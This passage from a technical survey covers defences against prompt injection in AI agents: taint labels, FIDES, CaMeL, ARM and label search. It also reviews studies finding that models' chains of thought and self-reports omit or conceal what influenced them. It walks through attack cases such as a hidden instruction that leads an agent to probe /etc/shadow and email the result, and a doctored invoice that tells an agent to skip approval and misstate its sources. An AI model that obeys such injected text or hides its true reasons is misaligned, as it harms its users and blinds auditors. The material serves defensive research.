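The next table gives the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic agent, checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
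| o1, basic agent, checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

The second row shows the effect of label creep. When the basic agent has to obey the policies, it completes 20% of the Slack tasks instead of 93.3%. Travel is an exception because the policies let many travel tools run in untrusted contexts as long as nothing confidential leaks. FIDES recovers much of the loss in the other environments.

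The paper's introduction reports a 6.3% performance loss from FIDES. This figure compares FIDES with the basic agent on o1, with policy checks off for both, so it reflects only the added difficulty of working with variables. The same comparison on GPT-4o gives 23.7%. Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would want to compare the protected system with an unprotected one. On o1, the simple average over the four environments is 60.8% for FIDES with checks and 84.0% for the basic agent without them, a difference of about 23 percentage points.

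Part of this loss is intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and prompt injections exploit the same behavior. A genuine bill and a doctored one get the same label if they come from the same source, so the policy blocks both. The tests also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which might have let the agent complete some of these tasks.

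### Later tests and deployment

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing with an unprotected agent is unfair, because real agents ask a person before taking consequential actions. They therefore count the approvals each agent needs on the AgentDojo tasks it completes. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that asks before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average. Adding labels so that the agent asks only when a call breaks the policy reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

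Prudentia is an agent that runs on top of FIDES and tells the main model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. It can also ask the user to *endorse* an untrusted text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. For an audit, the proxy has to record the endorsement, because the email influences the later calls as much as before but their labels no longer show an untrusted source.

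Microsoft has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and announced it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent, new security capabilities now released* (2026). This version treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label a web search tool, every page it returns gets the highest trust level. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

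Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to the GitHub Copilot CLI coding agent and to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent doesn't yet cover all tools. For other servers, Microsoft has published a labelling proxy, a gateway that adds labels to the traffic between an agent and its tools. For each tool, someone has to supply by hand an output schema, a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and a policy. GitHub's server labels files from private repositories as trusted, which is reasonable unless an employee has copied untrusted text, such as an outsider's bug report, into one of them.

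### CaMeL: writing the program first

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, but it restricts the plan more. It derives a program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. Tool results then supply values to the program without changing what it does next. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on tool results, whereas FIDES can open a variable, subject to the restrictions that follow.

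In the payment example, CaMeL can write a program that uses the approval tool if the policy note is part of the assistant's initial instructions. If the assistant has to fetch the note with a tool, CaMeL has already written the program when the note arrives, so the note can't change which tool the program calls. FIDES would let the main model read the fetched note and revise the plan, because the note is trusted.

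CaMeL's rigidity simplifies attribution because an auditor knows before the run starts that the invoice and the newsletter can't affect the plan. With FIDES, the auditor has to check which variables the main model opened. Both systems still let an untrusted document supply the value of an argument, so both need a separate rule about account numbers.

### Influence from a denied action

A blocked tool call returns no data, so these systems have nothing to label. But the agent learns that the call failed, and this can affect what it does next. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack that uses this. A hidden instruction tells an agent to read /etc/shadow, Linux's protected password file. The policy denies the request with a message that reveals the file exists. The agent then emails the attacker "shadow file exists on this host". The email contains nothing from the file, but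 the agent knew what to write only because of the denial.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) is a proxy between the agent and its tools that records denials along with ordinary data. It builds a graph whose nodes are tool calls, results, individual fields of results, and denied calls. Edges run from each call to its results and from results to the calls that use them. To find the trust level of a new call, ARM follows the edges backwards and takes the lowest level among the data it reaches, which is the join rule applied to a graph. It blocks calls whose trust level is too low.

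ARM also draws a "counterfactual edge" from each denied call to the next call the agent attempts, and blocks any call reachable through such an edge. It assumes that the next call may depend on the denial, without testing what the agent would have done otherwise. If the assistant tried to open a salary file, was refused and then tried to pay Harlow Paper, ARM would block the payment even if the two were unrelated. It can also miss an agent that waits before using what it learned from a denial.

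Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios:

- The agent tries to read the password file and then emails the fact that it exists.
- The agent reads an untrusted email about a wire transfer, passes the text through a formatting tool and sends the result to the finance department.
- The agent looks up a contact whose name is trusted but whose email address is not, and then writes to that address.

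ARM blocked all three scenarios, and a simpler baseline allowed all three. Each decision took less than a millisecond. The baseline mainly checks whether a value has appeared in the session's earlier tool calls, so it is much weaker than FIDES, which passes labels through tools and can label individual fields. FIDES would probably catch the second and third scenarios with a suitable policy. Whether it caught the first would depend on the rule for emails. The AgentDojo rule allows an email to be sent from an untrusted context if the confidentiality check passes, and the denied read added nothing confidential. A rule that requires a trusted context for every email would stop this one if the hidden instruction was in the context.

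These tests didn't use a language model, so they show that the graph represents the three patterns correctly, but not how often ARM would block legitimate work. The graph also requires a record of which data went into each call. If the software around the agent doesn't register any inputs for a call, ARM finds no earlier data and gives the call the highest trust level. FIDES instead counts everything in the context as an input to any text that the main model writes.

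### The claim that labels support

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes integrity labels as tracking "what sources influenced this data?" Under the join rule, the accurate wording is "could have influenced". If each label names its sources and S(c) is the set of sources named on a call c, the claim is

sources that influenced c ⊆ S(c).

It applies to the sources that the system tracks, and it holds on two conditions.

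The first condition is that every source has the right label. The forgotten web search, the pasted bug report and the visible message count all break this condition. A malicious tool description would also break it, because FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted. ARM ranks them below even untrusted tool results.

The second is *complete mediation*, meaning that every route from a source to an action passes through the tracker. Chinaei states that this depends on how people deploy ARM and that code alone can't guarantee it. A web search on the provider's own servers can bring text into the context before a proxy has labelled it. Text can also lose its label when the assistant saves it to a file. If the assistant saves a summary of the newsletter and opens it the next day, the summary has to come back with the newsletter's label.

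A source in S(c) is only a candidate for investigation. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses labels this way to prevent privacy leaks. Its system, FlowSeal, gives a second model every record that tracking has linked to an outgoing message, and that model checks the message for paraphrases of those records or coded references to them.

In the payment that FIDES handled, S(c) contains the request, the supplier record and the policy note, but not the invoice or the newsletter. The labels would be the same for a model that uses the approval tool for every payment.

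## Self-reporting: hint experiments and agent-written provenance records

The quickest way to find out why the assistant chose the approval tool is to ask it. It might reply that the payment exceeds £5,000 and that policy note D3 requires approval above that amount. If the reply is true, an auditor would learn more from it than from any label. A statement by a model or agent about which inputs it used is called a *self-report*. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and they often mention inputs there without being asked. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Most tests of faithfulness plant a hint in multiple-choice questions, where researchers can measure its effect.

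### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They built a bias into the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the answers to the worked examples in a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the bias systematically changed the models' answers but that their chains of thought did not mention it.

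Chen, Benton and colleagues followed with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested models trained to reason at length by planting six types of hint in questions from two academic tests, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only final results modestly increased how often models mentioned hints, but the improvement levelled off. When such training made models exploit hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

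Young repeated the experiment on 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several released since the earlier study. The paper describes all of them as open-weight, which normally means that anyone can download a model's parameters, but it lists the size of one as undisclosed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a question with four options and no hint, and record the answer.
2. Choose one of the three wrong options at random as the target. Ask again with a hint that points to the target, and record the answer and the reasoning.
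3. Count the hint as influential if the second answer is the target and the first was not.
4. Among the influential cases, count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a mention rate:

mention rate = influential cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influential cases

Suppose a model answers B without a hint, and the hint points to C. The case counts only if the model answers C when given the hint; if it answers B or D, the case is excluded, whatever the reasoning contains.

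With 498 questions and 41,832 runs, Young found 10,276 cases in which one of five text hints changed the answer to the target. (The sixth hint only moved the target to the top of the list of options. It worked 186 times, and the rates below leave it out.) Two automatic checks then looked for acknowledgements. One accepted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. They gave these mention rates, in percent:

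| Hint | What the prompt contains | Claude's judgement | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose the target in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the target is correct | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | A tag gives the target as the answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | An automatic grader expects the target | 77.7 | 80.6 |
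| Unethical | Someone found the target by breaking into the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Overall, Claude found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, and the other check found one in 82.6%. The professor's opinion hint ranks second from last by one check and first by the other, probably because a model can note the professor's view and then present its own derivation of the same answer, which mentions the hint without presenting it as a cause. Young had no hand-labelled sample to show which check is more accurate.

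With Claude as the judge, mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first between the two checks and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, although Young describes the ranking as stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in the earlier experiment. Young suggests as possible reasons that the hints were more explicit, the hosted model had changed, and the judge applied a broader criterion. A mention rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for invoices and policy notes.

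Whether a model reports an influence also seems to depend on the kind of influence. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, which would explain the high rates for the last two hints. Young also reports results from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, their reports may be more likely to mention a suspicious instruction in an invoice than a policy note that the model was right to follow.

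### Reasoning and visible answers

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined where the acknowledgements appear in the same experiment. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer the user sees. They appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning passages and in none of its 819 answers.

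These figures are rough because they depend on word lists that include "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation". A chemistry argument may call a result consistent with a theory without acknowledging any hint. The gap between reasoning and answers is still large enough to affect what a proxy can learn. With Codex, for example, the proxy receives only a summary of the reasoning. An auditor who read only the final answers would have found hint-related words in about a third of the cases.

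### Omission or inability

A report can omit an influence either because the model left out information available to it or because the model had no way to detect the influence. The first explanation applies to most of the 55.4%, since the model had the reasoning in its context when it wrote the answer. For the 11.8% with no mention in the reasoning or the answer, the experiment can't show which explanation applies.

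Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a reason into models' reasoning and then asked about it. They gave three open-weight models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, the models nearly always included one particular item, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence telling the model to avoid Einstein, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. The reason given was either hatred of humans or the use of Einstein's name by pseudo-scientific groups that had co-opted it.

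The insertion cut the share of lists that included the expected items from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Disclosure of the hateful reason ranged from 1.0% for Qwen3-8B to 17.9% for Qwen3-235B. The same two models disclosed the plausible reason in 14.2% and 70.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 35.3%. Other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover several scientific fields.

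The experiment is useful for auditors because it tests an implicit flow. The inserted sentence affects the list only by keeping Einstein off it, so a text search of the output would find no trace of the sentence. Self-reports in this setting usually don't reveal its influence either.

The 35.3% disclosure rate is hard to interpret because Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when a model's answer had changed, but also say they asked it for all 30,000 samples with an inserted reason. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the expected item in 43.6% of the samples with a plausible reason, and the question makes no sense there because the answer had not changed. If the 35.3% includes those samples, the disclosure rate among answers that did change could be as high as 63%. It also matters whether the model could still read its reasoning when asked, because some systems drop old reasoning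 from the next prompt. In at least one case the model evidently could, since its reply, printed in the paper, describes the inserted instruction in detail.

Hao and colleagues call the pattern concealment. They also found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity while explaining itself correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy, by up to 0.56. This correlation shows a resemblance to flattering or accommodating text, but not that the model had identified the true reason and withheld it.

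They also tried putting the same instruction in different places. The model attributed the omission to the user when the instruction was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the instruction was in its reasoning. The model apparently infers who wrote a text from where it appears, and gets this wrong when someone else has put text there. An attacker who gets a sentence repeated in the agent's own notes might benefit from the same confusion.

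These experiments come close to testing *introspection*, the ability to report on one's own internal state without relying on a guess that any reader could make. To test for it, researchers would need to compare the model's report with one from another model that reads the same transcript. If both name the policy note equally often, the first model's report shows no special access. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whom Young cites, found that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly, but this does not require knowing which document led to the answer. Siddiqui and colleagues use introspection as a baseline for their method of dropping labels.

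### What a missing mention leaves open

A chain of thought can help a hint change the answer without ever mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model computes with many numbers at once, and a short text has to leave most of that out. In their own experiments on three small models, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer. But replacing those chains of thought with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model.

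To measure that contribution, they mixed parts of different runs. Write p(question, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer. The hint's direct effect and its effect through the reasoning are

direct = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

where "hinted reasoning" is the text the model wrote when it saw the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, even though the reasoning never named the professor. In the payment example, the assistant might write "this is a large payment, so a second person should check it". That sentence could lead the model to the approval tool, but a reader would not learn from it that the policy note existed.

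Zaman and Srivastava also tried sampling more explanations. They generated 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers mentions the hint, among those where the hint changed the outcome. For n such answers, c of which mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 90% at k = 16. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

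This is less encouraging than it sounds for an auditor with one recorded run. If 12 of 100 answers mention the hint, the formula gives 89% for k = 16, but any single answer has only a 12% chance of mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Each additional sample adds another chance of a false mention. For two other hints, the rate hardly rose with k, which they take as evidence against chance mentions, but a very low rate per answer would have nearly the same effect. Their tests with the three dots are more convincing, because the results held when they excluded every chain of thought that contained the hint's own words.

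The hint design has another gap, which matters more for provenance. It counts true influences that a report omits, but not false ones that it includes. A model that ended every answer with "I relied on everything in the prompt" would score 100%. Such over-reporting is a form of label creep. To find out whether a named source deserves attention, researchers would also have to count how often models cite hints that didn't change their answers.

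The third step excludes cases where the model would have chosen the target anyway, so the design can't show what influenced overdetermined answers, such as an account number that appears in two documents. Young also ran each question only once without a hint. A model whose answer varies between two options from run to run may switch to the target by chance, and the experiment would attribute the switch to the hint.

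Models also reason unfaithfully without planted hints, which might be unusually hard to acknowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

### Who writes the record

Developers can also have the agent store a report with each action. The simplest way is to add a "sources used" field to every tool, which the model fills in when it makes the call. In the payment example, the model might enter D2, the supplier record. A proxy can check that D2 exists, that it was in the context before the call, and that it contains the account number. These checks catch an invented source, but they can't reveal that the model took the number from the invoice or that it should also have listed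 the policy note.

Other records come from the software around the model. Wang and colleagues separate two properties that apply to both kinds, how a record was produced and how well it is protected against later changes. In their survey, few systems had any reported protection that would make tampering visible. Such protection can prove that nobody has edited the entry "D2", but not that the entry was true when it was written.

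Many provenance systems build on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that describes how data came about in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as test runs) and agents. *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) uses PROV to log a small coding agent. The agent follows a fixed process diagram, and the software that executes the diagram writes the log as it runs. It records a start time, a status and a tool name for each action. prov:used connects an action to a file, and prov:wasInformedBy connects it to an earlier action.

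In this system, the software assigns the second relation by linking each action to the one immediately before it, although the relation sounds like a claim about influence. In the sample log, the agent runs some tests at 10:01, and at 10:02 the policy blocks a command that would have used the network. The log records that the tests informed the blocked command, but it contains no evidence that the agent would have behaved differently without them. If the payment assistant used the same scheme, its log would connect the payment to the inbox search that returned the newsletter.

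The log does provide good evidence of policy checks and approvals. If the software blocks a command under a numbered policy, it can record the policy, the reason and the decision, because it ran the check itself. It can also record who approved a risky action. Aryan and Ekaputra's system lets developers query the log for why an action was blocked or which other actions involved the same file, with median response times of 13 to 31 milliseconds. For what-if questions, the system only identifies actions worth replaying. Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet tested how accurately the queries reconstruct what happened.

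PROV-AGENT extends the PROV approach to agents. According to Aryan and Ekaputra, it records both tool calls and the model's reasoning steps. An auditor has to treat these differently, even if they appear in the same graph. Software can record that the model called a tool with certain arguments. It can also record that the model wrote "I used the supplier record", but that doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

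OpenTelemetry, which Wang and colleagues list among the foundations of agent tracing, is a general standard for following a request through several programs. Each program records its operations as timed entries called spans, and a span can include a link to the parent operation that started it. The developer's code or a library writes these entries, not the model. The parent link can show that the main agent started a subagent, but not which sentence in the subagent's report affected the payment. Uninstrumented operations leave no span.

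The format of an entry therefore matters less than whether its source could have known what it records. "The agent opened the policy note at 9:00" describes an event that a record from the file system or the tool can confirm. "The agent chose this tool because of the policy note" is a causal claim, and testing it requires a comparison with a run that had no note. A PROV graph can store both with the same relation, so a proxy should mark which entries it observed and which the model supplied.

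### Self-reports and automatic labels

Taint labels can list too many possible influences, while self-reports can leave some out. Under the join rule, every labelled input in the context stays on the list of possible influences unless something removes it. A self-report contains only the sources the model adds, and nothing marks an omission. If the assistant reports only the supplier record, an auditor can't tell whether the policy note had no effect or the model failed to report its effect. Labels also miss sources that arrive unlabelled, but a missing label is a configuration mistake that someone can find and fix in advance.

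An attacker can also influence a report directly. A doctored invoice could contain instructions for the assistant to skip the approval tool and list only the supplier record as its source. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking an agent to explain its own actions is unsafe because a compromised model can produce a harmless-sounding justification. Labels avoid this problem if code outside the model assigns and checks them, and software logs avoid it if the agent can't access them. A coding agent with permission to edit any file could edit its own log.

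In principle, self-reports do better on implicit flow. The model can write that the policy note determined the choice of tool, even though the call contains none of the note's text. A label also covers the note, but only because it covers everything in the context. A self-report could distinguish the note from the newsletter, which an auditor otherwise can't do. However, models mention such influences unreliably, as the lists without Einstein show.

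A report can also lose its source when one agent passes it to another. Suppose a subagent reads the policy note and tells the main agent, "Use the approval tool, according to D3." The main agent may omit "according to D3" from its own summary. If each of three agents independently preserves a source 70% of the time, the source remains after all three in 34% of cases. Given complete mediation, software can pass a label along automatically, without relying on a model to repeat it.

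Despite these limits, a self-report is a good place to start an investigation. It takes one question or a few extra words per call, it needs no access to the model's internals, and people can read it. It can also describe how inputs combine. For example, "The amount is above the limit in the policy note" points to the user's request and the note together, a pair that an auditor might otherwise find only by testing many combinations. If the context contains twenty documents, the auditor can first rerun the model without the ones it named. If the model then chooses a different tool, the auditor has evidence, after only a few requests, that those documents influenced the choice. If it chooses the same tool, the other documents may still have influenced it.

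Chains of thought can be useful for monitoring in the same way. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be informative about bad behaviour even when it doesn't fully reflect the model's computation. An alarm that goes off when the reasoning mentions a hidden instruction will catch some attacks, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that no attack occurred.

### Training reports against ablation: SelfCite

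The best reply to these objections is that developers can train models to give reports that agree with causal tests. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did this for citations. Their model answers questions about long documents and adds the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement. To score a citation, they remove the cited sentences from the context and measure how much less likely the statement becomes. They also keep only the cited sentences and measure how likely it remains. Write C for the full context, E for the cited sentences and r for the statement:

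drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

reward = drop + hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model states that "payments above £5,000 need approval" and cites the sentence in D3 that sets the rule. The statement has a probability of 0.6 with the full context, 0.05 without that sentence and 0.5 with that sentence alone. With natural logarithms, the drop is 2.48, the hold is −0.18 and the reward is 2.30. Citing the newsletter would get a strongly negative reward, because the statement would be likely without the newsletter and unlikely with it alone.

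Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model generates ten citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. They also train the model to prefer the winning citations over its original ones, so that it can produce better citations without ablation when people use it. The training used about 2,000 questions and SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

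The reward alone would encourage a model to cite too much, because citing the whole context would give a hold of zero and usually a large drop. The researchers therefore exclude most candidates longer than 384 tokens. In the training pairs, they also add random nearby sentences to short losing citations so that the model doesn't simply learn to write longer citations.

On LongBench-Cite, a set of five long-document tasks, the average citation F1 score rose from 73.8 for the starting model to 77.5 with best-of-N sampling, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. The score combines how fully the citations support each statement with how many of them are relevant, as judged by GPT-4o. A second model, first trained on citations from an ablation method, improved from 65.7 to 71.5. So a reward based on ablation can improve a model's citations without human labels.

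Although the reward measures influence, the benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether each citation supports its statement. It doesn't test what the model relied on, so a higher F1 is only indirect evidence that the reports have become more causally accurate. A better test would compare new citations with the results of new ablations.

The reward handles the duplicated account number better than leave-one-out testing does. If the model cites only the supplier record, the invoice still provides the number after the record is removed, so the reward stays near zero. If the model cites both, removing them makes the number very unlikely, and the reward is high. But best-of-N sampling can pick this answer only if one of the model's proposals cites both.

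Applying the method to agents would raise further problems. Chuang and colleagues tested it on statements in answers and summaries, not on decisions about tools. In the formula, r could be replaced with "the call uses the approval tool", but someone would have to build the training data and test whether this works. The formula also requires the probability of a fixed output under several contexts, which a hosted model may not provide. The ablation leaves the model's earlier statements in place, so it measures only a source's direct effect.

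Zaman and Srivastava also warn about training models to mention planted hints. In one attempt they cite, the test cases closely resembled the training data, so it is unclear whether the models would also mention influences that nobody planted. It is similarly unclear whether a SelfCite model's training would carry over from ordinary documents to a doctored invoice containing instructions on what to cite. After training, the model writes its citations without running any ablation, so a false one would pass unnoticed. Running an ablation for that payment could expose the false citation, but the evidence would then come from the ablation rather than the model's report.

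## Dropping labels by running the model again: permissive label propagation

Ablation can also shorten a taint label. The join rule keeps the label of every document in the context, but Siddiqui and colleagues proposed dropping a document's label when the other documents are enough to produce the answer. They wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet studied how to propagate labels through language models, and published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

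FIDES hides untrusted text before the main model can read it. This method lets the model read everything and then checks how much of it the answer needed:

1. Run the model on the prompt and all the documents.
2. Search for less restrictive labels whose documents still make the same answer about as likely.
3. Choose one of these labels and run the model again with only the documents it permits.
4. Return the new answer with the new label, and discard the original answer.

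### Measuring whether fewer documents are enough

Each label L′ defines a *subcontext* of every document whose label is at or below L′ in the lattice. In the payment example, the subcontext for "trusted" contains the supplier record D2 and the policy note D3, but not the invoice D1 or the newsletter D4. The user's request is the prompt, so it stays in every run.

To compare contexts, Siddiqui and colleagues use *perplexity*, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model. For an answer y of n tokens,

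perplexity(y) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the model is certain of every token, the perplexity is 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. The *utility* of a context is the negative of this number, so a higher utility means a likelier answer. A label L′ is *λ-similar* to the label of the full context if

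utility(all documents) − utility(subcontext for L′) ≤ λ.

Removing documents may raise the perplexity of the original answer by at most λ, a tolerance the developer sets. Suppose the tokens of the payment call have a typical probability of 0.95 with all the documents and 0.93 with only the trusted ones. The perplexity rises from 1/0.95 = 1.053 to 1/0.93 = 1.075. This increase of about 0.02 is well within 0.2, the tolerance in the paper's agent test, so the search would drop the untrusted label.

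### The label search

The paper illustrates the search with four documents, each with its own label. Document A gives the social security number and date of birth of person 1. For person 2, document B gives the number, document C gives the date, and document D gives both. The user asks for both details of both people. The search starts from the full label, ABCD, and removes one document at a time:

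- ABC passes because it contains all four facts. AB, AC and BC fail, so the search keeps ABC.
- ABD passes, and so does AD. Neither A nor D is enough alone, so the search keeps AD.
- ACD passes and leads to AD again.
- BCD fails because it contains nothing about person 1, so the search doesn't continue from there.

The result is the set {ABC, AD}, and the application chooses between the two. Leave-one-out testing would find that only A matters, because the answer stays the same when B, C or D alone is removed. The label search handles this kind of overdetermination better because it looks for sets of documents that suffice, instead of measuring each document's effect.

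Even so, the search in this example tests 12 of the 14 smaller combinations. The number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of documents if each has its own label. But it never exceeds the number of labels, and a system with only "trusted" and "untrusted" needs one test. If the prompt lists the documents from most to least trusted, each test only removes text from the end, so the provider can reuse most of its earlier computation.

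Siddiqui and colleagues assume *monotonicity*, meaning that adding a document never lowers the utility, to guarantee that the search finds every minimal label. They acknowledge that real models often violate this assumption because irrelevant text can distract them. Suppose B and C each distract the model when D is present, so ABD and ACD both fail although AD would pass. The search would then never test AD and would return only ABC. The application would miss a valid option, but the label it received would still be correct for the new answer.

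### Why the system generates a new answer

Perplexity can badly underestimate the influence of a document that changes only one important token. Suppose the assistant obeys the doctored invoice and skips the approval tool. The call has 40 tokens, one of which selects the ordinary payment tool. That token has a probability of 0.99 with the invoice and 0.05 without it, while every other token stays at 0.95. Removing the untrusted documents raises perplexity only from 1.05 to 1.13. With a tolerance of 0.2, the search would wrongly accept the trusted documents as enough to explain the call.

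The system discards the original call and runs the model again on the request, the supplier record and the policy note. The model does not see the hidden instruction in this run, so it will most likely choose the approval tool. Although the search was seriously wrong about influence, no text from the invoice could enter the new call. If the system had kept the original call and only changed its label, the attacker's payment would have gone through as trusted.

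Mistakes can still make the answer worse. Suppose the company has no supplier record, so the invoice is the only source of the account number. If the search drops the invoice, the model may ask the user for the number or make one up. An invented number would be labeled "trusted", because the label means only that no untrusted document supplied it.

As with FIDES, the guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. Siddiqui and colleagues treat the model's earlier outputs as labelled documents too, so a proxy that removes the invoice must also remove any summary or encrypted reasoning block the model wrote after reading it.

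For an auditor, the method works best before a tool runs, because the proxy can hold the original call and send the new one instead. If a payment has already gone out, the search can show that the trusted documents were enough to make the call likely, but not that the model relied on them.

### What the choice of label can carry

Siddiqui and colleagues state that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label, even if other documents contain prompt injections. This is true once the label is fixed, but the search reads every document to choose the label, so an excluded document can affect which documents the second run receives.

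Suppose the purchasing and accounts departments have different account numbers for Harlow Paper, and company policy allows a call based on either record. The newsletter prints the number that purchasing uses, so the model puts that number in its first call. The search finds that purchasing's record is enough, and the second run, given only that record, produces the same number. If the newsletter had printed the other number, the payment would have gone to the other account. The final call is labeled with purchasing as its only source, although the newsletter determined which of the two records the model used.

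With only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", there is just one trusted subcontext, so an excluded document can't determine which of two trusted answers the system returns. It can still determine whether the system returns a trusted answer. Siddiqui and colleagues recognise that an attacker can degrade the service this way, by adding distracting text until the search can no longer improve the label.

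Labels that depend on secret data can also leak it. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, demonstrate this with a short program, where h is secret and l is public:

l := True
tmp := False
if h then tmp := True
if not tmp then l := False

If h is true, the third line changes tmp and raises its label to secret. The last line then leaves l as True. If h is false, tmp stays false and public, and the last line sets l to False. Either way, l ends up with the same value as h but keeps its public label.

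The label search could leak in a similar way. Suppose the assistant has a confidential list of suppliers to be dropped, and an outsider's email tells it to quote the list if Harlow Paper is on it and otherwise to reply "noted". If the original answer quotes the list, the model needed the list to produce it, so the label stays secret and the policy blocks the reply. If the answer is "noted", the public documents are probably enough to produce it, and the system sends the reply. The outsider can therefore tell whether Harlow Paper is on the list from whether a reply arrives. With two labels, the choice of label reveals at most one bit per answer. With 14 separately labelled documents, there are 2¹⁴ possible labels, so the choice could reveal up to 14 bits.

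*Robust declassification* is a security property that rules out such attacks. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), it allows a program to disclose some secrets, but attackers may not influence whether the program discloses anything or what it discloses. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes a test for this property, in which two runs with different attacks must release the same information. The label search would fail this test, because a different email could make the reply depend on a different supplier.

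Buiras and colleagues address the problem by giving each label a label of its own. In the label search, this second label would have to cover every document the search read, so only people allowed to read all of them could see the result. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, applies a related rule in which any step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition that led to it. If a proxy treated the label search as such a condition, the new answer would get back all the labels the search had removed.

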